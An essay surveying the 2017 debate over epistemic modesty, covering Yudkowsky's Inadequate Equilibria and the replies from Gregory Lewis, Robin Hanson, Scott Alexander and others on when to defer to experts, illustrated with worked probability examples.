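# Defences of Epistemic Modesty in Reply to Yudkowsky's Inadequate Equilibria

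## What Yudkowsky's book argued against deferring to experts

Epistemic modesty is the practice of giving other people's judgement much more weight than one's own when the two conflict. The hard cases are those where someone has looked into a matter, thinks the experts are wrong, and has to decide how much weight to give that opinion. A dispute about such cases broke out in autumn 2017 over Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Inadequate Equilibria*, a short book that appeared chapter by chapter on two internet forums. Yudkowsky, who works on decision theory and the safety of artificial intelligence at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that an outsider can sometimes know better than the experts, and that examining the experts' incentives helps to tell when. The later chapters attack what he called modest epistemology, a family of arguments that one should distrust one's own reasoning when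 others disagree. Gregory Lewis published a defence of a strong form of modesty in the same weeks.

A credence is the probability a person gives to a claim being true. The object level is the evidence and arguments about the question itself, as opposed to evidence about who is likely to be right. Someone takes an inside view when they weigh the object-level evidence for themselves, and an outside view when they go by how people or cases of the same kind usually turn out. In *Blind Empiricism*, a chapter of the book, Yudkowsky (2017) describes an experiment by the psychologists Buehler, Griffin and Ross that shows the appeal of the outside view. People who had planned their Christmas shopping in detail expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, and people who only named a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. A shopper who had used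 last year's finishing date instead of a plan would probably have made a more accurate prediction.

In arguments about disagreement, people also use "outside view" to mean deferring to others, on the ground that experts are usually right when amateurs disagree with them. The two uses should be kept separate. You can look up last year's shopping date without deferring to anyone, and if a field's forecasts have mostly failed, its record is a reason not to defer to it.

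### The older case for deference

In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that if two perfect Bayesian reasoners have the same priors, and their credences in a claim are common knowledge between them, then those credences must be equal. A Bayesian reasoner revises credences by the rules of probability, and a prior is the credence held before the evidence comes in. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's credence, knows that the other knows this, and so on. The credences must be equal because each person's credence is evidence for the other. Suppose two such people start at 50 per cent and each then sees one independent piece of evidence, which takes one of them to 75 per cent (odds of 3 to 1) and the other to 40 per cent (odds of 2 to 3). When they exchange credences, each can work out how strong the other's evidence was and combine it with their own. Multiplying the two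 odds gives 2 to 1, so both arrive at about 67 per cent.

The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson extended the result in "Are Disagreements Honest?". They showed that, even under weaker assumptions, if two people with the same priors persistently disagree, at least one of them is making a mistake. Both can see that they disagree, but that alone gives neither a reason to think the other is the one who is mistaken.

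In March 2007 Hal Finney, a software developer, responded to this kind of worry by proposing to adopt the majority view by default on most questions and to leave it only for very strong reasons. He argued that people are biased towards overconfidence and that the average opinion of humanity is likely to be less so. Hanson, in *Challenges of Majoritarianism*, thanked Finney for stating the position and listed difficulties it would have to meet, beginning with whether to take a linear or a geometric average. (For guesses of 1 and 100, the linear average is 50.5 and the geometric average is 10.) Yudkowsky treats Finney as an extreme case of something common. The people he met who held milder versions tended to cite the Dunning-Kruger experiments, in which the worse-scoring half of test-takers thought on average that they had beaten about 60 per cent of the others, which would make feeling skilled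 poor evidence of being skilled.

### Share prices and the Bank of Japan

Yudkowsky begins his positive case with the short-term relative pricing of heavily traded shares, which he thinks is what civilisation does best. Suppose you believe, on public evidence, that Microsoft's shares will rise by 5 per cent in the next two months. Thousands of professionals have the same evidence. Any of them can buy without asking permission, those who are right make a fortune, and their buying raises the price until the opportunity is gone. So if you think you have found such an opportunity, you are probably mistaken. Here Yudkowsky is as modest as anyone, and accepts the market's price as though it were his own belief.

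The argument holds only under certain conditions, and Yudkowsky spends much of the book considering what happens when each one is missing. For example, nobody can short-sell a house (borrow it, sell it, and buy it back later for less). Even if ten thousand fund managers expect house prices in a boom town to collapse, they have no way to push them down. Prices there can therefore stay plainly too high, and an outsider who knows this can't profit from it.

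Money plays little part in other cases. In a toy model of academic research, researchers seek citations and grantmakers seek prestige, so nobody takes on a project that would save many lives but bring neither. One altruist cannot rescue the project, because an altruistic researcher would still need a grantmaker, and an altruistic grantmaker would still need a qualified researcher. Yudkowsky calls a system inadequate when it leaves known, valuable improvements undone because nobody able to make them would gain by doing so.

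His main example is the Bank of Japan. In early 2013 he wrote in a draft that the Bank was creating far too little money, and a friend whom he calls John asked how he could claim to know. Japan had an ageing population, few women in work and heavy regulation, any of which might explain the slump, and experienced economists ran the Bank. Yudkowsky's answer is that nobody was in a position to profit by correcting the error. Only the Bank controls Japan's money supply, and its governors get no bonus if the economy grows by a trillion dollars. Investors who see the mistake have already marked Japanese shares down for it, so they cannot profit by betting on it, and their bets would not change the policy anyway. This argument removes the presumption that the Bank must be right, without proving it wrong, so ordinary arguments about the policy itself may be enough to decide the matter.

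Yudkowsky also did not claim to have found the mistake himself. He had read economists' blogs, especially Scott Sumner's, noticed whose predictions came true, and followed the reasoning as best he could. He remarks that picking the likely winner among four runners is much easier than winning the race. He expects people to beat the experts less often than the book's reputation might suggest. He thinks a person might improve on civilisation's knowledge, after years of work, up to twice in a lifetime, and might put together a better answer for their own use from existing dissenters about once a year. The only thing he expects people to do often is take a side in a dispute that experts are already having.

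In April 2013 the Bank of Japan, under a new governor, set out to double the money supply. Yudkowsky reports that real GDP (output adjusted for inflation) then grew by 2.3 per cent, after a downward trend. He was wrong about the trend. Barnett (2023), in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, found from official figures that output had not been falling before 2013, apart from the Great Recession, that it grew by about 2.0 per cent in 2013, and that no clear change of trend followed. Hausman and Wieland, two economists who made an early evaluation of the new government's programme, put average growth from 1993 to 2012 at 0.8 per cent, which is slow but still positive.

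A graph cannot show what would have happened without the new policy, but economists who have tried to estimate this do find a gain. Hausman and Wieland credit the programme as a whole with 0.9 to 1.7 points of extra output growth. The Japan Times (2024) reported a paper by the Bank's own economists, which found that the stimulus raised the level of output by up to 1.8 points on average between 2013 and early 2024, and inflation by up to 0.7 points. In an economy of very roughly five trillion dollars a year, 1.8 per cent is about 90 billion dollars annually, or about a trillion over the whole period. That is the top of the range, and it comes from economists assessing their own employer's policy. The Bank also conceded, according to Kihara and Yamazaki (2024) in *BOJ says unconventional policies cannot replace traditional rate policy*, that the easing had not been effective enough to anchor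 inflation at its 2 per cent target. Sumner, answering Barnett, thought the policy had helped but the book's talk of trillions was excessive. It seems that Yudkowsky took the right side of the dispute but misread the test that he thought had vindicated it.

Yudkowsky's other main example is his wife's severe winter depression, which a standard light box had not helped. He found no published trial of the obvious idea of using much more light. He hung about 130 LED bulbs in their home, and her depression mostly lifted. In *100,000 lumens to treat seasonal affective disorder*, Sandkühler, Brochhagen and colleagues (2022) later reported a trial with 62 patients, which found very bright rooms about as effective as the standard box.

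Yudkowsky found that people often answered this sort of reasoning by appealing to the outside view. He accepts that appeal for shopping trips and student essays, where the cases are alike and people usually err in the same direction. When the causes differ from case to case, each side can choose the comparison that suits it, which he calls "reference class tennis". He describes a founder who was developing a product he disguises as "Snowshoes" and who expected the company to grow no larger than the average firm in the neighbouring "Flippers" trade. When Yudkowsky asked how many people would be better off with the new Snowshoes, the question sounded like fantasy to the founder.

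### The chapter "Against Modest Epistemology"

A defender of modesty could accept everything Yudkowsky says about incentives and still ask what qualifies an amateur to judge them. Yudkowsky approaches this question by imagining that he has to design a brain that will have flaws. It would spend most of its time on the object level, meaning questions about the world itself. It would spend less on the meta level, meaning how reliable the authorities and the brain itself are, and would judge its own failings by the same standards as other people's. It would rarely reason about that reasoning, and would need no special skill to do so. He thinks anyone who spends more time on their own competence than on Japan's interest rates is focusing on the wrong thing. He makes an exception when you have strong local evidence that someone else is a better judge of who is thinking clearly. In that case, he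 thinks you should stop taking your own verdict on that at face value.

Yudkowsky had learned the exception from Anna Salamon, a colleague who later headed the Center for Applied Rationality. They disagreed about how to teach people to disregard sunk costs, the money and effort they can't recover. Yudkowsky wanted to write a careful script for local groups to follow. Salamon wanted to find some volunteers, improvise a session and see what happened. He explained that most such attempts fail, so they would learn little from a failed improvisation. The script took two months to write, and it failed miserably when an experienced organiser tried it.

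Yudkowsky concluded from this that his meta-rationality, the skill of judging who is reasoning better in a disagreement, oneself included, was not noticeably better than Salamon's. She had heard and understood his reasons and still disagreed, and at that point he had judged himself more likely to be right. This conclusion was narrower than "Salamon is usually right", and he says he had not kept count of whose first guesses were better. For once the conditions of Cowen and Hanson's result held, and from then on he hesitated to disagree with her, especially when she had heard him out. He points out that the usual modest rules would have given the wrong advice here, because two people do not make a majority and Yudkowsky had the stronger public reputation.

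Some people think everyone should treat everyone this way. They argue that we cannot all be more meta-rational than average, and that any reasoning that places you above average is suspect because a young-Earth creationist has such reasoning too. Yudkowsky replies that the world would look very different if the average person on the street were Salamon.

A crackpot could say the same. Yudkowsky considers this worry central to modesty and gives two replies. The first draws on Flon's Law, a programmers' saying that no language will ever make it difficult to write bad code. He argues that a determined crackpot can likewise misuse any advice about reasoning, and that trying to make the advice crackpot-proof does not make it good. The second is that a reasoner should use all the available evidence, a principle he takes from the physicist E. T. Jaynes. If you know Bayes's rule and want to estimate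 your own accuracy, you need P(accurate | knows Bayes's rule), because P(accurate) leaves out something you know.

He then tries to state the principle that modest people must be relying on, which he calls Rule M. Under this rule, you start with a very broad description of what you believe, such as "my way of reasoning is better than average", which fits both people who trust scripture and people who trust Bayes. You then find out how often people who fit the description are wrong. If most of them also consider themselves exceptions, you must assume that you are wrong as often as they are on average, and you may not ask how people in your own narrower group have done.

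Yudkowsky thinks the rule leads to absurdities. One man suggested to him that we each treat our brain as a black box that emits opinions and was assigned to us at random, so we can't assume we got a good one. Yudkowsky replied that the man should then average his opinion with everyone else's and arrive at a probability of perhaps 80 per cent that God exists. The man answered "just no". Yudkowsky objects that anyone allowed to give that answer has kept the discretion to overrule the majority, which modesty was meant to remove. Polling only eminent scientists does not solve the problem, since a believer can just as easily poll only priests.

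Yudkowsky also imagines the first machine that really is far more intelligent than any human. Many people have sincerely believed this of themselves, and so far all of them have been wrong. Many of them were patients in psychiatric hospitals. Under Rule M, the machine should conclude that it is a patient too. It may remember in detail how engineers built it, but this doesn't distinguish it from the patients, who also have detailed stories.

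The case of the dreamer shows most exactly how Rule M ignores your own evidence. Suppose a third of all the moments at which people believe they are awake occur in dreams. Under Rule M, your credence that you are awake now is two thirds, and nothing you notice can change it. Now suppose you read a line of print, look away, look back and find the same line. For illustration, say this happens 99 times in 100 when people are awake and 5 times in 100 when they are dreaming. The odds that you are awake were 2 to 1. Multiplying them by 99/5 gives nearly 40 to 1, a credence of about 97.5 per cent. A second independent check of the same strength, with the same result, would raise the odds to about 784 to 1.

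Rule M excludes the factor of 99/5 on the ground that a dreamer might also report passing the check. The 5 in 100 already accounts for the dreamers who would. If print held still as reliably in dreams as in waking life, the factor would be 1 and two thirds would be the correct answer. Yudkowsky objects that Rule M gives two thirds whatever the factor is. He had written years earlier that dreamers may not know they are dreaming, but "when you are awake, you know you are awake".

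Yudkowsky's "true rejection" of modesty, the reason whose removal would change his mind, is that he had seen no sensible formal theory underneath it and no modest people who outperformed others by using it. He presents this, rather than these absurdities, as his main reason. He writes that he would start giving modesty very serious attention if he saw both such a theory and such people.

### Fear and status

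Yudkowsky then says why he thinks the view attracts people, having waited because he considers it bad form to explain an idea away before arguing that it is false. Part of his explanation is what he calls anxious underconfidence, a fear of trying and failing that is far out of proportion to the consequences of failure. He mentions someone who had programmed in every previous job but wanted three months of study before risking an interview, and someone who liked physics but trained as a nurse because success was certain. Attempting only what one's reference class usually manages is socially safe, because nobody laughs at a person who fails at something ordinary.

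The rest of it is status regulation, the urge to put down anyone who claims a higher standing than others have granted them. Yudkowsky says that he does not feel this urge and was late to recognise it. His best evidence for it is that he keeps hearing people accuse the ambitious of overconfidence but almost never hears them accuse someone who falls short of their own track record of underconfidence, though both are equally errors. These are impressions from conversations in his own circle, where he estimates that 90% of the advice he gives in person is to aim higher. He also warns that a suspect motive does not make a conclusion false. He disliked even raising the suspicion about John, who by then had won money from him in a bet on the speed of AI progress.

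## Lewis's defence of strong modesty, October 2017

Gregory Lewis, a doctor who was then researching catastrophic biological risks, posted *In defence of epistemic modesty* on 29 October 2017. Yudkowsky had published only the first chapter of his book, which went up the day before on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good). Lewis therefore defends the kind of view that Yudkowsky was attacking and anticipates some of his arguments, but does not answer the book chapter by chapter. A reader who had encouraged Lewis to post the essay worried that people would take this strong version to be all that Yudkowsky meant by modesty.

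Lewis begins with a weak form of modesty that almost everyone accepts. If you think the bins go out on Thursday and all your neighbours have put theirs out on Tuesday, you should at least doubt your memory. He then defends a much stronger thesis, that in virtually all cases your credence should be "dominated by the balance of credences" among your epistemic peers and superiors, and that your own conviction should count for no more than that of one other peer. Epistemic peers are people as likely as you to be right about the question, and superiors are people more likely to be right. He means this as practical advice as well as an account of ideal reasoning.

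### Splitting the difference

Lewis's main argument concerns two peers, Adam and Beatrice, who disagree about whether a tree is an oak. They have argued at length and know all of each other's reasons, but Adam's credence is still 0.8 and Beatrice's 0.4. An outsider, Oliver, who knows only their credences and that they are peers, has no reason to favour either, so he should settle on 0.6. Lewis argues that Adam and Beatrice should do the same. Adam may be baffled that the shape of the leaves doesn't persuade Beatrice, but she is just as baffled that it persuades him, and either could be missing something.

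A small calculation illustrates what they gain. It scores each credence by its squared error, which is the square of its distance from 1 if the tree is an oak and from 0 if it isn't. Lower scores are better.

| | Credence | Score if it is an oak | Score if it is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Beatrice | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Average of their two scores | – | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Both at 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 |

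Whatever the tree is, their average credence of 0.6 scores 0.04 better than the average of their two scores, but worse than the better of the two. Adam's 0.8 scores best if the tree is an oak, and Beatrice's 0.4 scores best if it isn't, so anyone who could tell in advance which of them was closer would do better to side with that person. Lewis assumes that nobody can tell, because he makes them peers. He says that even if a hidden bias pushes Adam's credence up by 0.4, Beatrice would beat the average credence only by luck.

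Lewis denies that Adam is setting aside everything he knows about leaves. Adam's 0.8 already summarises his reasons, so they affect the average through it. If he moves away from 0.6 because the leaves still look convincing, he counts those reasons twice. For example, if he averages the 0.6 with his own 0.8 to get 0.7, he gives his own judgement three quarters of the weight and Beatrice's one quarter, although they are equally reliable.

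The symmetry between Adam and Beatrice is a good reason for them to end up with the same credence, but it doesn't show that this must be the average. Lewis quotes a case from Hal Finney, the defender of majority opinion, in which averaging fails. Two coins land out of sight. You learn that the first is heads, another person learns that the second is heads, and each of you reports a probability of 1/2 that both are heads. The average is 1/2, but the right answer is 1, because anyone who had seen tails would have reported 0.

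Lewis treats such cases as degenerate. He concedes that straight averaging isn't quite the right rule, but expects a more exact one to give much the same results. That expectation seems reasonable when peers share all their evidence, but less so when they don't, and he recommends meeting in the middle in both cases. Aumann's two Bayesians, who hold credences of 75 and 40 per cent based on separate evidence, should agree on about 67 per cent, whereas averaging would give 57.5.

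### Crowds and experts

The case for averaging gets stronger with more people. When many people guess how many sweets are in a jar, the average is usually more accurate than nearly all of the individual guesses. In Lewis's toy model, the guesses scatter around the true number, and the expected error of the average is one person's expected error divided by the square root of the number of guessers. Averaging ten people's guesses therefore cuts the expected error to about a third, and averaging a hundred cuts it to a tenth.

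This rule requires the errors to be independent. Suppose the errors of any two people have a correlation of 0.25, perhaps because they all read the same newspaper. The average of n people's guesses then has a typical error √(0.25 + 0.75/n) times that of one person. For a hundred people this is about 0.51 instead of 0.10, so they do roughly as well as four independent guessers. For ten people it is 0.57, and it never falls below 0.5 however many people are added. The average is still much better than a lone guess, but most of the hundred add very little. A commenter on LessWrong, the other forum where Lewis posted, raised a more basic difficulty. The model assumes that the guesses centre on the truth, and someone who thinks a whole field has gone wrong denies this.

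Most people are not peers on most questions, so Lewis adjusts the weight given to each person's opinion. He imagines a population of perfect reasoners who all hold the correct credence. Overnight they pick up biases and lose knowledge, each to a different degree, and they wake with different credences and no memory of the original. To recover the original credence, they should look at how their credences vary with reliability. If those least affected tend to hold higher credences, the original was probably higher still. Lewis thinks we should treat our own disagreements the same way.

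Lewis argues that when experts are much more reliable than you, your own view should count for almost nothing. He compares the amateur's brain to a sundial and the expert's to an atomic clock, and once you have read the clock, checking the sundial adds nothing. His rule of thumb is to find the expert class, the group whose judgement a modest person would defer to on the question. If its members agree, you should believe them, and if they don't, you should have little confidence in any answer. To an outsider, someone who takes a side in macroeconomics after months of study is one more amateur on that side, and Lewis says the amateur should see it that way too.

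Some people resist deferring to experts because they have an argument that seems to settle the matter, such as the introductory economics argument that employers will sack workers who are worth less to them than the minimum wage. Lewis cites a poll of 38 American economists who divided fairly evenly on whether a higher minimum wage would reduce low-skilled employment. They all know the introductory argument, so they presumably know other relevant things as well. Other people think they have evidence that the experts lack. Lewis advises them to estimate what the experts would think after seeing it, and then to show it to them. He also suggests a bet in which a contrarian and a sceptic each predict an expert's reaction to the contrarian's work, and whoever is wrong pays the expert's fee for reading it.

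Lewis asks anyone who dismisses the experts as biased, "How are you better?" Economists may have a poor record of prediction, but that gives you an advantage only if yours is better. If ideology distorts their judgement, it may distort yours too. A drug company has bad incentives, but it still profits from drugs that work, so it may know more than a well-read layman. Even if you discredit professional philosophers on consciousness, intelligent people outside universities have also thought about it for years, and they may not agree with you either.

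Lewis accepts that contrarians are sometimes right. He compares the most admired ones to venture capitalists, who are right more often than chance would predict but still wrong more often than right. This is his impression of the people he has watched, and he has not counted cases. He thinks a modest person should let a good contrarian's dissent lower their confidence in the consensus without adopting the contrarian's view.

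### Does the view undermine itself?

Lewis admits that most epistemologists reject strong modesty, so a modest person should apparently defer to them and stop being modest. He suggests that these philosophers may mean only that you are entitled to keep your view, not that you will be more accurate if you do. He also points out that other theories have trouble when applied to themselves; a Bayesian, for example, has difficulty assigning a credence to Bayesianism. Lewis's working solution is "Be modest, save for meta-epistemic norms about modesty itself", which he calls inelegant.

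The exemption is more than inelegant, because it lets Lewis do what he tells other people not to do. He keeps his belief in modesty because he finds the arguments for it convincing, although most of the relevant experts do not. A commenter raised this objection again under *In defence of epistemic modesty distillation*, a summary that a forum user called Luise posted in 2023, and apologised for sounding like a troll. The commenter added that calls for modesty in the middle of an argument often feel the same way.

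### Choosing the expert class

Suppose you had asked in the early 1940s whether anyone would soon build explosives many orders of magnitude more powerful than existing ones. Experts on explosives would probably have said no, and the physicists of the Manhattan Project would have said yes. To choose whom to ask, you would need to know that the question was about physics, which is already object-level knowledge. Lewis grants that choosing experts this way starts to look like an inside view and leaves room to fudge the answer.

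Lewis suggests ways to decide whom to defer to when two groups disagree. You could ask whether members of one group changed their minds after talking to the other, or what a third party with access to both decided. The American and German governments, for example, both acted on the physicists' view of the atomic bomb. One commenter replied that a layman could not have learned the governments' view "without getting shot". Lewis also suggests working out yourself how the parts of a question fit together and deferring only on the parts. Astronomers who called space travel infeasible agreed with rocket scientists about the acceleration it needed, and lacked expertise only on whether a rocket could produce it.

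Another gap, pointed out by the philosopher John Halstead, is that you could accept that peers deserve equal weight and then decide that anyone who disagrees with you is not a peer. His example was supervaluationism, a theory of vague words such as "heap" that many able philosophers hold but he thought he could refute. Lewis replied in the comments that you should lose confidence in your reasons rather than in the people who disagree with you. Otherwise, a crank who disagrees with every mathematician could conclude that mathematicians are fools. If supervaluationism were the consensus, he would advise Halstead to accept it even though it seemed false to him. Halstead answered that a person's mistakes on one question lower our trust in them on the next, so it would be strange if those mistakes could never lower our trust on the question where we found them. Lewis allowed that it may be right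 to demote people somewhat when the truth is obvious, but thought that in those cases we are relying on the agreement of many other people.

Carl Shulman, a researcher who had discussed the essay with Lewis, challenged him to give credences for some hard cases, expecting them to be absurd or to show that Lewis was covertly abandoning his method. Lewis put theism at 0.1. He gave little weight to the number of believers because they did not form the belief independently. He also discounted philosophers of religion, who are mostly theists, because believers are more likely to enter the field. Better-informed people tend to be atheists, but some excellent reasoners are religious, which kept his figure well above zero. He gave 0.005 to the resurrection of Jesus and 1 in 100,000 to a real case of cold fusion. None of these figures is absurd, but the one for theism depends heavily on his judgement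 about which groups to discount, and a believer applying the same method could weight them differently.

Lewis weights people by reliability and lets any good evidence of reliability change the weights, so Yudkowsky's Rule M does not describe his view. He can therefore avoid the 80 per cent credence in God that Yudkowsky pressed on his black-box acquaintance, and a superintelligent machine with a record of correct answers could tell Lewis how it was better. Like Rule M, though, his view does not let you treat your own sense of having the better argument as evidence that you are the better judge.

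### Impressions and all-things-considered beliefs

If everyone deferred to experts, nobody would look for new evidence and the experts' mistakes would survive. Lewis answers this objection by separating two credences. An impression (Lewis's "credence by my lights") is the credence you would hold on your own reading of the evidence, and an all-things-considered belief (his "credence all things considered") is the credence you hold after counting other people's opinions. You can develop an unpopular theory, argue for it in public, and still believe that it is probably wrong. Lewis quotes the economist Scott Sumner, who thinks of himself as a worker ant nudging the profession towards the truth, but says that a dictator should implement the consensus policy rather than his own. Lewis admits that few people may be able to spend their lives on a theory they expect to fail, and that good research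 may need some overconfidence.

The distinction also keeps modest people from giving some opinions too much weight. Suppose the impressions of Adam, Beatrice and a third peer, Charlie, are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4, which average 0.53. Beatrice defers to Adam halfway and announces 0.6. Charlie mistakes this for her impression, averages 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and gets 0.60. He has counted Adam's opinion one and a half times and Beatrice's only half a time. In a large group, this error could lead people to settle on a view that most of them would find implausible if they judged for themselves. Lewis therefore recommends stating your impression in public and keeping your all-things-considered belief mostly for your own use.

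Zabel (2017), in *Comment on 'In defence of epistemic modesty'*, replied the same day that this point was essential and that Lewis had underemphasised it. She wrote that most reasonable people she knew had never explicitly thought of the distinction, and she gave the two credences shorter names, "impressions" and, for the modest ones, "beliefs". She preferred to hear both, and would rather hear only someone's impression than only their belief. She feared that calls for modesty would push people towards giving only their beliefs.

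According to the EA Forum's *Independent impression*, Finney, a well-known defender of majority opinion, asked readers of a blog in 2008 to suggest a name for the beliefs we would have held if other people's disagreement had not persuaded us. Yudkowsky, a well-known critic of modesty, suggested "independent impression". Hanson later noticed that it is hard to separate these impressions from beliefs we take from others. If you remember looking something up in an encyclopedia long ago, for example, it is unclear whether you have your own impression or somebody else's belief.

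### Two claims and a disputed record

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, commented that the two sides probably agreed about ideal reasoning but that they differed over matters of fact, such as how often institutions fail and how well people can judge their own competence. Lewis reduced the dispute to two claims that Yudkowsky's position requires. The first is that experts fail fairly often, and badly enough for a sensible outsider to expect to do better. The second is that outsiders can reliably tell when they have. If both are true, he argued, an outsider can bet confidently against experts in those cases. If either is false, the outsider may still investigate as if their own impression were right, but should believe the experts.

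An invented example shows how much depends on telling the cases apart. Suppose the experts are wrong on 10 of 100 yes-or-no questions. An outsider spots 8 of those 10 failures, but also sees failure in 18 of the 90 cases where the experts are right. The outsider is therefore right in only 8 of 26 dissents, or 31 per cent. That is still about three times the success rate of dissenting at random, which shows real skill and matches Lewis's description of the good contrarian. To be right more often than not, the outsider would have to cut the 18 false alarms to fewer than 8.

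Lewis and Bensinger disagreed about the record of the rationalists, the community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writings on reasoning. Bensinger thought that Yudkowsky and his circle had a very strong record, which was evidence against modesty, while Lewis thought the record counted heavily in favour of modesty. Lewis credited the community with one major success, on AI, and little else. He thought the Bank of Japan was a weak example because Yudkowsky had taken the argument from a recognised authority. He also reported that specialists in quantum mechanics, free will and animal consciousness were usually unimpressed by the rationalists' answers, even when they agreed with the conclusions. Another commenter said this did not match their conversations with physicists.

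Bensinger argued that new ideas can take decades to spread through a field, so rationalists who import them early may be ahead of the specialists. Lewis thought decision theory was evidence against this. Several academics had seen the work of Yudkowsky's institute on the subject, and he understood their reactions to range from lukewarm to scathing. Bensinger recommended two newer papers as better introductions. Lewis said that he was no decision theorist and had not examined the arguments himself. The experts' reaction is weak evidence on questions like these, since you would expect it whether the rationalists or the field were wrong.

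Pablo Stafforini, whom Lewis had also consulted, used betting records as evidence instead. He cited Yudkowsky's joke about his own "amazing bet-losing capability" and contrasted him with the economist Bryan Caplan, who almost always sides with the consensus and had won every bet. But the joke is poor evidence against contrarians. Yudkowsky made it after losing two large bets in 2016, one against a computer beating the Go champion Lee Sedol and one against Donald Trump being elected. He reported that both times he had been on the same side as the superforecasters, people with top records in forecasting tournaments.

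Stafforini also quoted Shulman as saying that Yudkowsky's approach had repeatedly led him astray, and Shulman then gave his full view himself. He credited Yudkowsky with several striking successes, but thought he assumed too readily that a field was dysfunctional and should check more carefully for good reasons behind its practices. Shulman thought Yudkowsky had done that checking for the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which the unobserved parts of the wave function are real. Physicists working on the question know one another's arguments and have published them, so an outsider can check whether the opponents have a reason that the supporters have missed. Shulman had seen nothing comparable from Yudkowsky on nutrition. He added that deciding who counts as a peer or a superior often requires similar checking, because you may have to learn a lot about a dispute before you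 know whose track record applies to it.

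## Reviews by Hanson and Alexander, and the replies that followed

Lewis thought the dispute depended on how often experts fail and on whether outsiders can tell when they do. Robin Hanson, who used to share a blog with Yudkowsky, pressed the second question in *Why Be Contrarian?* (2017), his review of the finished book.

Yudkowsky had told readers they might make a major advance very rarely, find a better answer to a problem of their own about once a year, and often pick the right side when experts disagree. Hanson thought few people would dispute the claim about major advances. He thought picking sides mattered most in readers' lives, but that most of the book was about personal problems.

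He agreed with Yudkowsky that individuals can often beat official advice on these, because institutions reward experts for things other than giving good advice. Officials sometimes base a motorway sign's recommended exit on the wishes of residents who want less traffic, so a driver with a GPS can do better. Doctors recommend treatment too often, and investment advisers recommend active funds when an index fund would do.

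None of this requires anyone to disagree. Everyone, including doctors, could accept that doctors overtreat, and a patient could still gain by declining treatment. So broken institutions don't explain why people disagree, or why a reader should expect to know which of two disputing experts is right. Hanson concluded that Yudkowsky had really written two books. He highly recommended the larger one, on institutions, but thought the smaller one, on disagreement, largely failed.

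To pick sides reliably, you would have to be more meta-rational than the disputing experts, not just more than the general public. Yudkowsky offers his knowledge of Bayes's rule, sunk costs and debiasing techniques as signs that he reasons well. Hanson accepts that these could be signs, as could relevant experience, which Yudkowsky often lacks. But he found no evidence in the book that they work in practice, or that their effect is large enough to justify the disagreements Yudkowsky allows himself. Yudkowsky had noted in an accompanying essay that, for any given bias, about 10 per cent of undergraduates don't show it in laboratory tests, and he thought he could match them with practice. Even if he can, that is far from showing that he can judge monetary policy better than economists do. His remark that picking the winner of a race is easier than winning it doesn't show this either, because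 the experts in a live dispute have also picked sides, many of them wrongly.

Hanson tried to supply the missing step himself. If high-status experts deny that bad incentives affect their advice, and most people are reluctant to contradict them, then people willing to be cynical will be right more often. That might justify siding with low-status dissenters against high-status experts, but Yudkowsky often sides with the high-status experts. Hanson's best guess was that Yudkowsky thinks he and his associates care more about the truth than other people do. Hanson points out that people on many sides of many disputes say this about themselves. Some of them are right, but the book does little to help readers find out whether they have overlooked signs that they are not among them.

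Hanson makes a concession to people attempting a major advance. They have to question the usual accounts anyway, and they are much more likely to succeed if they are better judges than most. Suppose you have a 10 per cent chance of being such a judge, and would succeed 5 per cent of the time if you are and 0.1 per cent if you aren't. About 85 per cent of your total chance of success then comes from the case where you are a better judge, so you lose little by working as though you were one. Your credence that you are one should still be 10 per cent. Hanson suggests making the assumption only within the topic of the attempted advance, though he suspects people may find this separation too hard.

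### Alexander on when the outside view helps

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander borrowed Hanson's division of *Inadequate Equilibria* into two books for his own *Book Review* (2017), published on 30 November. He admired the part on institutions, which he called a work of theodicy, concerned with how a world run by the invisible hand of the market can contain so much that is bad. The attack on modesty disappointed him most, because he thought Yudkowsky never properly addressed how often the outside view is useful.

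His father, for example, used to attend sales presentations for time-shares and come out of each one convinced he should buy. When the family reminded him that everyone who bought a time-share regretted it, he would answer that the salespeople had explained why this one had no hidden problems. Eventually he accepted that he was a typical member of the group "people impressed with time-share presentations" and stopped trusting the feeling, although he still found the presentations convincing. The three Christs of Ypsilanti were psychiatric patients on one ward who each believed he was Jesus. Each could see that the other two were deluded but, unlike the father, none concluded that his own evidence was no better than theirs.

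The same reasoning can go badly wrong. About half of Americans believe in creation, so about half are mistaken whichever side is right, and someone who stopped there would give evolution a credence of 50 per cent. You might object that the best biologists accept evolution, but a creationist can reply that the most learned preachers reject it. You then both belong to the group of people who think their own side is better qualified to judge, and half of that group is wrong too. Alexander thinks the right response is sometimes to refuse outright to reason this way. But he also imagines one of the Christs refusing in the same way, on the ground that the archangel Gabriel spoke to him, while his rival only saw a dove, which anyone could hallucinate.

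One of Alexander's examples suggests a way to tell such cases apart, though he doesn't offer it as a rule. When he was young he read books about Atlantis and ancient astronauts, and found them all convincing. Nobody had written a good refutation of most of them, but the few that somebody had refuted were just as convincing as the rest, so his being convinced was very poor evidence that a book was true. Yudkowsky's dreamer tests whether he is awake by checking whether a line of print holds still. Alexander's conviction was like a test that gives almost the same result whether the dreamer is awake or asleep. A person can ask how often any feeling of conviction has been right in cases where the answer later came out. Biologists have a record of such cases, though a creationist may dispute it, and the patients had none.

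Doubting one's own judgement can also lead to further doubt. *Epistemic modesty* (2017), a post on the blog Thinking Complete, describes someone who becomes a little less confident to allow for flaws in their way of reasoning, then corrects again because the corrected way may have flaws too. If each round removes a tenth of the remaining distance from 50 per cent, a credence of 90 per cent falls to about 64 per cent after ten rounds and keeps falling. The credence would settle at a higher figure if the corrections shrank quickly enough. The blogger doubts that they can, because meeting one equally good reasoner who confidently disagrees should be able to take you to 50 per cent. Yudkowsky's answer in the book was to stop after a level or two and return to the question itself, which is sensible advice for someone whose judgement is already good.

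Alexander also doubted Yudkowsky's explanation of modesty as a way of keeping people in their place. Someone who has never taken a mathematics class is very unlikely to have solved a famous open problem, and saying so needn't have anything to do with their status. People who wrongly dismiss an outsider may only be misapplying a rule that usually works.

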